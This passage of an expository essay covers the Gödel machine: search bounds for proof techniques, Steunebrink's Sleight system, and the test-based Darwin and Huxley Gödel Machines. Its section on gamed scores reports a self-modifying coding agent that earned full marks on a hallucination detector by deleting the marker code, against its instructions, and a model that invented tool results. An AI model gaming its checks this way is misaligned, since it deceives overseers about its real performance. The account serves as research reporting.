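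They do give up part of Schmidhuber's original aim, to "eliminate the restrictive need for human effort". A machine given a hand-written first proof may later find others by itself, but its first success is not evidence that it will. If the second target theorem requires an unrelated technique of 20 instructions, the bound for finding it is again above 10⁴² steps.

### Biases learned from examples

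A designer can set the bias with a statistical model instead of by hand. The model, typically a neural network, takes the beginning of a proof technique as input and gives a probability for each possible next instruction. Training adjusts the model until it gives high probabilities to the instructions in techniques that have worked before.

Suppose the model gives each correct instruction of a 20-instruction technique a probability of 1/2. The technique's probability is then 2⁻²⁰ instead of 2⁻¹²⁰. If the technique runs for a million steps, the bound falls from 5.3 × 10⁴² steps to 4.2 × 10¹², which takes about 70 minutes at a billion steps a second, not counting the time needed to run the model.

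A badly trained model could slow the search, but mixing it with the old bias limits the slowdown. If half of the search time goes to techniques chosen by the model and half to the old search, every technique keeps at least half of its old probability. The bound is then at most twice what it was without the model. The split has to be by time rather than by the number of techniques tested, because otherwise the time spent running the model would also slow down the old search.

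The designer can mix the two biases once for each whole technique or at every instruction. Suppose the model gives 19 of a technique's 20 instructions a probability of 1/2 each, but gives the remaining one a probability of zero. If the searcher mixes over whole techniques, only the half of the search that uses the old bias can find this technique, and 1/P is 2¹²¹. If it mixes at every instruction, each of the 19 gets a probability of about 0.26 and the remaining one gets 1/128, so the technique's probability is about 2⁻⁴⁴. But mixing at every instruction can slow the search by more than a factor of 2. If the model is wrong about all 20 instructions, the technique becomes 2²⁰ times less probable than under the old bias. The designer can also divide the time equally among the model alone, the old bias alone and the instruction-level mixture, and the search then takes at most about 3 times as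 long as it would with the best of the three.

Training would also take time, about four months for a run of 10²⁵ steps at 10¹⁸ steps a second. That is well worth it for a speed-up of 2¹⁰⁰, and it happens before the machine's life begins. Training data is harder to obtain. No running machine is known to have proved a useful rewrite, so the model has no examples of successful techniques and must learn from other kinds of proofs.

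### Levin tree search

*Levin tree search* is a version of Levin search for problems in which every solution is a sequence of steps, such as moves in a puzzle or inferences in a proof. The possible sequences form a tree, in which each node represents the steps taken so far and each branch from it represents a possible next step. A model called the *policy* gives every branch a probability. The probability π(n) of a node n is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to it, and its depth d(n) is the number of steps on that path.

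The search always continues with the unexplored node that has the lowest value of d(n)/π(n). If n* is a solution, the search examines at most

d(n*) / π(n*)

nodes before finding a solution, not counting the starting point.

The proof of this bound uses the fact that the value d/π increases along every path, since the depth rises and the probability cannot. The search therefore examines no node with a value above B, the value of n*. Each end point of the examined part of the tree has a depth of at most B times its probability. No end point lies on the path to another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and their depths to at most B. Every examined node is on the path to some end point, so the search examines at most B nodes.

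For 20 steps with a probability of 1/2 each, the bound is 20 × 2²⁰, or about 21 million nodes. If each run of the model takes 10¹² computation steps, the search takes up to 2.1 × 10¹⁹, or 21 seconds at 10¹⁸ steps a second. At that speed, the four trillion steps for running the techniques add only four microseconds.

The following table gives the bound for a short proof and for a 500-step proof. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, a 20-line rewrite would need a proof of at least 500 steps.

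| Probability of each correct step | 20 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 million nodes | 1.6 × 10¹⁵³ nodes |
| 0.9 | 164 nodes | 3.8 × 10²⁵ nodes |
| 0.99 | 24 nodes | 76,000 nodes |

A model that chooses the correct step half of the time makes short proofs easy to find, but a 500-step proof remains out of reach. At that length, raising the probability of choosing each step correctly from 0.9 to 0.99 makes an infeasible search feasible. Splitting a long proof into intermediate results also helps a great deal, provided that a person or program can find the right ones and the searcher can prove each separately. Ten proofs of 50 steps, with a probability of 0.9 per step, need fewer than 100,000 nodes in total.

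Levin tree search counts nodes and assumes that each step finishes. This works for inferences, which are quick to apply. But a proof technique can run forever between two instructions, so searching through techniques also requires the time limits of BIOPS.

### The most that learning can save

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) examines how much past data can speed up such a search. It builds on Solomonoff's idea that reusing parts of old solutions shortens the description of a new one. The shorter description reduces the exponential factor in Levin's bound, even if the solver has never faced the task.

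Their central theorem gives the largest possible speed-up as

log speed-up = I(h : D).

Here h is the solution, D is the training data, and I(h : D) is their *algorithmic mutual information*, roughly the number of bits the data removes from the shortest description of the solution. If a solution takes 120 bits to describe without the data and 20 bits with it, as in the 20-instruction example, their mutual information is 100 bits, and training can make the search up to 2¹⁰⁰ times faster.

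The theorem treats data and hand-written hints alike. A million proofs about geometry may contain a lot of information, but they speed up the search for a target theorem only as far as they shorten that theorem's description. The result is also an upper limit on the speedup, since a particular model may learn much less from the data than they contain.

Achille and Soatto derive a further limit for tasks that come from the same source as the training data. The logarithm of the speed-up is at most K(q), the length of the shortest program that describes the source q, so a simple source allows only a limited speed-up however many examples it produces. Suppose a designer has no real target theorems and writes a 50-bit program that generates practice theorems. Practice on its output can speed up the search for other theorems from that generator by a factor of at most about 2⁵⁰. Once the searcher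 has learned the generator's rules, further examples don't help with the next one.

For training data without such a limit, the paper assumes a form of *Hilberg's law*. According to this law, the information that two long stretches of human-generated data share keeps growing as a power of their length, n^β, with β between 0 and 1. From this assumption, Achille and Soatto derive

log speed-up(n) = T^β − β · T / n^(1−β)

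where n is the number of training tokens (pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) and T is the length of the reasoning that solves the task. With T = 10,000 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, the result is 50 for ten thousand tokens, 95 for a million and 99.5 for a hundred million. It never exceeds 100. If the logarithms are in base 2, the last hundredfold increase in data makes the search only about 23 times faster. With β = 0.9, the limit would be about 4,000 instead of 100. The benefit of training therefore depends heavily on β, and nobody has measured it for proofs about self-rewriting programs.

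These results apply to tasks with a checker that can tell whether a proposed answer is right. Achille and Soatto call this restriction "admittedly narrow", since most real problems also require learning what counts as a good answer. Proof search meets the condition because check() recognises a target theorem, but the solver's own task of collecting reward over a lifetime generally doesn't. The results also concern language models, which reason by generating a random sequence of tokens rather than by running a fixed program. To cover them, Achille and Soatto extend Levin's bound to systems that move between states with certain probabilities, and replace the average length of the reasoning with a new measure called *proper time*.

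A model trained on past searches might also help decide when to stop. When a system can forecast how much its reward will improve with further effort, Achille and Soatto treat the decision as a *Pandora's box problem*, in which a searcher pays to open boxes with unknown contents and keeps the best thing found. A known rule determines which box to open next and when to stop. A Gödel machine's Scheduler needs a similar forecast to decide how long proof search is worthwhile. Achille and Soatto consider tree search the best method in the worst case when no forecast is available.

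### Trained provers and target theorems

Schmidhuber's list of frequently asked questions includes the objection that automated theorem proving is very hard, and that the systems of the time could not prove nontrivial theorems without human help at crucial points. He replied that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, increasingly relied on automated search, and that traditional provers did not even use proof techniques or O()-optimal search. The objection is somewhat weaker now that trained language models can write long formal proofs. These models are the most plausible way to find a target theorem in a realistic time, but their successes so far are not evidence that they can find one.

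Tests of provers usually supply the statement to prove, and it usually comes from a problem that people have solved. The Gödel machine's searcher has to find the rewrite as well as the proof. Most possible rewrites are useless or harmful, and there is no guarantee that the searcher's axioms allow a useful one. A prover for ordinary mathematics can also draw on a large body of earlier proofs about the same objects, but no such body exists for one particular machine, its environment and its future proof search. By Achille and Soatto's theorem, the speed-up from training may therefore be much smaller.

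Proofs about software are closer to what the Gödel machine needs, but they would establish only facts about code and hardware, not the effect on reward.

The amount of computation a search needs matters as much as whether it succeeds. Suppose a prover solves 80 of 100 test problems when it may try each one up to 1,000 times. The other 20 might need 2,000 attempts each, or 2¹⁰⁰, and the success rate does not show which. If one attempt takes 10¹⁵ steps of computation, the prover uses up to 10¹⁸ steps per problem. The machine in the break-even model, with a lifetime of 10¹⁵ steps and a tenth of its time for searching, could use only about 9 × 10¹³ steps, so its lifetime would end before the prover finished its first attempt. Achille and Soatto make a related point about language models in general. They note that a system with enough computing power can solve every checkable task by brute force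 without having learned anything, and they propose measuring success per unit of time or computation.

A more informative test would use a small simulated computer with complete axioms, a simple solver and a rewrite that people have already proved useful. Researchers could first give a trained prover the rewrite and have it search only for the proof, then have it search for both. They would have to count every step, including those for running the prover's model, and compare the total with the reward the rewrite brings in over the rest of the machine's life.

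## Attempts to build a Gödel machine, and systems that test instead of prove

By 2011, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber had built part of what such a test needs: a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs as a program on an ordinary one) for code that can inspect and rewrite itself. They said it could run the first Gödel machine implementation written in such code. The experience led them to refine the design, and they published a further account in 2012.

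One refinement seems to concern the target theorem. In the 2003 design, its two sides differ only in the switchbit. The programmer brocbyte (2021), in *goedel-machine*, gives a different form in notes that appear to follow the 2012 account:

u(s, {wait_until(t), switchprog()}) > u(s, {scheduler})

The left side is the utility of waiting until time t and then running switchprog, and the right side is the utility of letting the scheduler continue. Each side specifies which code runs next, so the theorem no longer needs a switchbit.

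The notes list two ways to search for such a theorem. The searcher can generate a candidate switchprog and evaluate the inequality for it within a time limit. This gives every proof attempt a definite goal, but most candidates are useless. The searcher can also derive theorems from the axioms and test whether each one is equivalent to a target theorem. This can produce general results that later proofs reuse, but most of the theorems have nothing to do with any rewrite. HSEARCH is another possible starting point. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber therefore described a family of implementations that differ in how they search for proofs.

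### Sleight

Sleight, the system that Steunebrink described to MIRI in 2013, consists of a virtual machine and a compiler for the programming language Scheme. A running program can read and change the machine's internal registers. These include the values of all variables and the call stack, which records the subroutines that have started but not finished. Sleight stores all code in variables, so a program can also rewrite its own source code while it runs. A program can easily break itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

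Steunebrink also wanted programs to control when they inspect themselves. A machine that could adjust its registers only at 2:00 every night would have full access to its own code but could not choose when to use it. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, which gives 50 million opportunities a second, or one every 20 nanoseconds.

By default, Sleight pauses a process during an inspection. This avoids the problem with state2theorem that a value may change while the machine is reading it. A program can also inspect a process that keeps running, including itself, but then each step of the inspection may alter what it is inspecting.

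Giving a program full access to its own running state raises a further problem. An interpreter is a program that carries out another program's instructions, so a program needs access to its interpreter to change how its own instructions work. If the interpreter can also change how its instructions work, it needs an interpreter of its own, and so on without end. Programmers call this a reflective tower. Steunebrink objected that the rules of an infinite tower would be circular or have no foundation. A proof searcher could not work with such rules, because it needs a fixed set of axioms about how its code runs.

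Sleight has only one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. It moves up a level by taking a state off the stack and continuing from there, and moves down by saving the current state on the stack. Steunebrink called this design a "reflective bungalow". A proof about it has to describe only one interpreter.

He considered the technical problem of inspection at any time solved, but the proof search remained unsolved. He was still encoding the rules of the virtual machine, which correspond to the Gödel machine's hardware axioms, in a program that the machine itself could run. He also did not yet know how existing theorem provers would handle running code that had limited resources and contained the prover itself. Löb's theorem was another possible obstacle.

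### From proofs to experience

In 2013, Steunebrink told MIRI that he was "not too optimistic" about starting a Gödel machine and waiting for results. He expected that people would have to spend a lot of time testing and correcting their AI systems, as schools do with children. He was also already working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program.

By 2017 Steunebrink had turned to what he called experience-based AI. In slides on AI safety, he proposed that self-modifications should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible (Steunebrink, 2017). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* quotes him as distrusting a designer's proofs because "We cannot accurately describe the environment in all its complexity". In Gödel machine terms, he doubted the environment axioms more than the logic. An agent may meet a situation that the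 proof did not cover, and it will lack the resources to find the best action.

Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) later outlined a different system, Holon, which infers properties of a whole system from properties of its parts. Like the Gödel machine, Holon reasons about itself, but it uses methods from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them. No known later publication reports that anyone finished the Gödel machine implementation.

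### The record of proved rewrites

As of December 2026, no known publication reports a running machine that proved a rewrite useful for its own utility and then carried it out. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites the 2012 work and says that a feasible implementation "remained elusive" until agents based on large language models arrived, but its example replaces proof with testing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several systems as inspired by the Gödel machine. One of them, Gödel Agent, rewrites its own code while running, but the survey presents it as a way to explore possible agent designs, without mentioning proofs.

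Two papers from July 2026 come closer to the original in different ways. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* gives a mathematical proof that its design for self-improvement is equivalent to the Gödel machine and inherits the global optimality guarantee. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* concerns agents that change themselves and write proofs in Lean. But a correct proof of a benchmark theorem shows only that the agent can prove that theorem. A target theorem would have to be about the agent's own code and future reward.

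A proved speed-up would not be enough either, since a correct and faster program does not necessarily bring more reward. Suppose a compiler compiles its own source code and proves that the optimised version produces the same output in half as many steps. This is a proof about a rewrite of itself, but it does not prove a target theorem because the compiler has no utility function. The result would still be a valuable step towards a Gödel machine.

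The absence of a report is stronger evidence about well-known projects than about small experiments, because somebody may have built a toy example without publishing it or calling it a Gödel machine. If it used a hand-written proof technique for the lever environment, it would count as a genuine proved rewrite, but not one the searcher found on its own.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Their example is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. An extra tool for running tests may help such an agent or confuse it, depending on how the model was trained. A proof that the tool helps would need axioms that predict the model's behaviour, and nobody has such axioms.

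Their system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. The first agent can run commands and can edit a file only by overwriting all of it. The language model stays fixed, and the agents change only the Python code around it. In each round, the system does the following:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Give another language model the records of the parent's failures, and have it propose one improvement.
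3. Have the parent write this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

A parent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is its score between 0 and 1, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. If neither has children, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times more likely to become a parent than one that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely. The system therefore explores weaker agents as well, in case their descendants do better.

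The main experiments ran for 80 rounds on two sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several languages. To save money, Zhang and colleagues first gave each agent ten tasks, then 50 more if it could edit code. On SWE-bench, the strongest candidates received another 140 tasks.

On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20% to 50%. One successful change let the agent replace specific text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Another made it try again if its first attempt changed only test files. When the original agent wrote all the modifications, the best score was only 39%, so later agents seem to have become better at improving agents. When the system kept only the latest version instead of an archive, it reached 23%.

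A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, much of it for testing. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. Roughly 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, and testing those 41 on 60 tasks each would cost over $14,000. On Polyglot, 60 tasks cost about $5 with a smaller model.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, also gave up formal proofs because searching for them can be intractable. They criticise the Darwin Gödel Machine for choosing parent agents mainly by their own scores, since an agent that is good at programming tasks may produce poor descendants.

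They instead judge an agent by its *clade*, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. The biologist Julian Huxley used this term for lineages with a common ancestor. An agent's *clade-metaproductivity*, or CMP, is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search budget runs out. This depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the system estimates it from the existing ones:

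estimated CMP = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A solves 10 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 2 and 3 of 20. Its estimated CMP is 15/60, or 25%. Agent B solves 6 of 20 and each of its two children solves 12 of 20, so its estimate is 30/60, or 50%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is therefore more likely to extend B, even though A itself solves more tasks than B.

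For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centred near that agent's estimate, and it extends the agent with the highest number. It samples this way because an estimate based on few tests is unreliable. The distributions narrow as test results accumulate and the budget runs down, so lineages with uncertain estimates can be extended early in the search even if their estimates are not the highest.

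The system also decides after every step whether to create an agent or test an existing one on a single task. It creates a new agent when the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests there are about 55 agents, averaging 14 or 15 tests each. The system can stop testing an agent that fails its first tasks and use the remaining tests on better ones.

The table gives the main results of both systems.

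| System and tasks | Before | After | Reported cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% | $22,000 and two weeks |
| Darwin, all of Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | No total given |
| Huxley, SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 56.7% | 517 CPU-hours |
| Huxley, Polyglot subset | 20.3% | 30.5% | 347 CPU-hours |
| Huxley, all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified | 53.2% | 61.4% | No total given |

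The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the Huxley experiments used newer language models and different numbers of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the Darwin method with those newer models and a limit of 800 tests. It reached 53.3% on SWE-bench in 1,231 CPU-hours and 27.1% on Polyglot in 2,385 CPU-hours.

The reduction in CPU-hours is substantial, although part of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel. The advantage in scores is much less certain. Scores of 56.7% and 53.3% on 60 tasks differ by only two tasks (34 and 32), and the difference on Polyglot is also about two.

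CPU-hours also leave out most of the expense, since the language models run on other computers. Wang and colleagues say that producing their results cost about $5,000 for all the methods they compared, but they don't give a price per run.

### Noisy and gamed scores

Both systems find working rewrites at a cost that a research group can afford. The rewrites run to dozens of lines of code, whereas BIOPS could not find even a 20-instruction proof technique in a realistic time. The language model makes this possible by proposing plausible changes from the start. About half of the Darwin system's modifications produced an agent that could still edit code, which random changes would almost never do.

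But a test result is only an estimate of how good a rewrite is. Suppose two agents each have a 50% chance of solving any given task, and each attempts 60 tasks. The first will beat the second by at least four tasks about a quarter of the time. Choosing the best of many agents makes the error larger. Among 50 such agents, the best would on average solve about 39 of the 60 tasks, or 65%, although all 50 are equally good. These figures overstate the noise in practice, since some tasks are easy for every agent and others are hard for all of them.

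The Darwin system's results on Polyglot seem to include an error of this kind. On the subset that guided the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, compared with 14.0% for the original. On the full set, the scores were 30.7% and 14.2%, so the improvement shrank from 24 points to 16.5.

Tests with other models gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer language model than the one used in the search, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the original only 19.0%. On Polyglot, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced o3-mini, the best agent scored 36.8% and the original 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models, but the Polyglot figures hardly support this.

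Another source of error in the Huxley system came from running many tests at once, because agents tend to finish easy tasks sooner than hard ones. Many agents therefore solved all of their first ten completed tasks but did much worse later. Wang and colleagues report that this bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests, but agents in the smaller experiments averaged only about 15, so it may have affected some choices.

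More tests reduce random errors, but they don't help if a rewrite raises the score in an unintended way. Zhang and colleagues observed this in a separate experiment. Their language model sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result without running the tool. To detect this, they had the software add special markers whenever a tool ran, and checked whether the model copied these markers into its own text. Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding invented tool use.

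One agent reached 1.67 with changes that partly solved the problem. Another reached the full 2 points after only two modifications in its lineage, by removing the code that added the markers. The model could no longer copy them, so the detector found nothing. The agent's instructions forbade changing the markers, and Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code. They discovered the removal by inspecting the agent.

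Requiring a proof might not have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's utility function were the detector's score, and its axioms described the detector correctly, it could prove that removing the markers raises its utility. A proof establishes only that a rewrite achieves the stated goal, so the designer still has to state the right goal.

Testing also requires an automatic way to tell good results from bad ones. In Der Spiegel (2026), a researcher named Yang calls verification "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems. A program that can't evaluate its own inventions may get stuck after the first round of improvement. Programming tasks come with tests for this, but many other tasks do not.

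### How closely the Huxley-Gödel Machine approximates the original

The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* says that the Huxley-Gödel Machine partially implements the original concept. Wang and colleagues make a more precise claim. They prove that a system with access to the true CMP of every agent could act as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

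- Only the final agent's score counts, so the machine earns no reward during the search.
- The machine can repeat every test under the same conditions.
- Its axioms are complete and include full knowledge of the utility function.
- Finding proofs costs nothing, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known budget.

In this simplified setting, the machine has a current agent, the parent, and a modified version, the child. It keeps one to produce the next child and never returns to the other, so the final agent must belong to the clade of the agent it keeps. The expected final score after keeping an agent is therefore exactly that agent's CMP. If both CMP values were known, the machine could keep the agent with the higher one without further proof that this was the better choice, an argument Wang and colleagues call "a simple observation".

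CMP preserves an important feature of the target theorem by taking later rewrites into account. Judging an agent by its descendants is therefore closer to the original Gödel machine than judging it by its current score.

But the theorem assumes that proof search uses no resources, so it can't show that a Gödel machine would be practical. Knowing the true CMP would also mean knowing how good the best future descendant will be, which is at least as hard as the proof searcher's problem.

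The actual system has only an estimate, and Wang and colleagues give no bound on how much its errors could reduce the reward. They checked the estimate against the best score that each agent's descendants eventually reached, leaving out the most closely related test results so that the estimate could not simply contain the answer. On SWE-bench, when estimates based on more tests were given more weight, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin system's measure. With equal weights, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.41. The clade estimate appears to be better, but the size of its advantage depends on the weighting.

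The Huxley-Gödel Machine can also change less of itself than the original Gödel machine. Its agents can rewrite their tools and working methods, but not the formula for estimating CMP or the rule for choosing which agent to extend. The Darwin system's selection rule is fixed too, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their limited computing budget. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, the later Hyperagents system also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable.

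The assumption of repeatable tests matters most outside software development. A programming task can restart from the same files, and a bad agent can stay in the archive, but a robot may be unable to start over. Schmidhuber worked on self-modification under this restriction in the 1990s, before he proposed the Gödel machine. Wang and colleagues describe his Success-Story Algorithm, which at certain checkpoints undoes self-modifications that were not followed by a higher long-term rate of reward. This requires neither proofs nor repeated trials, but restoring the old code does not reverse physical effects such as used fuel or a fall from a cliff.
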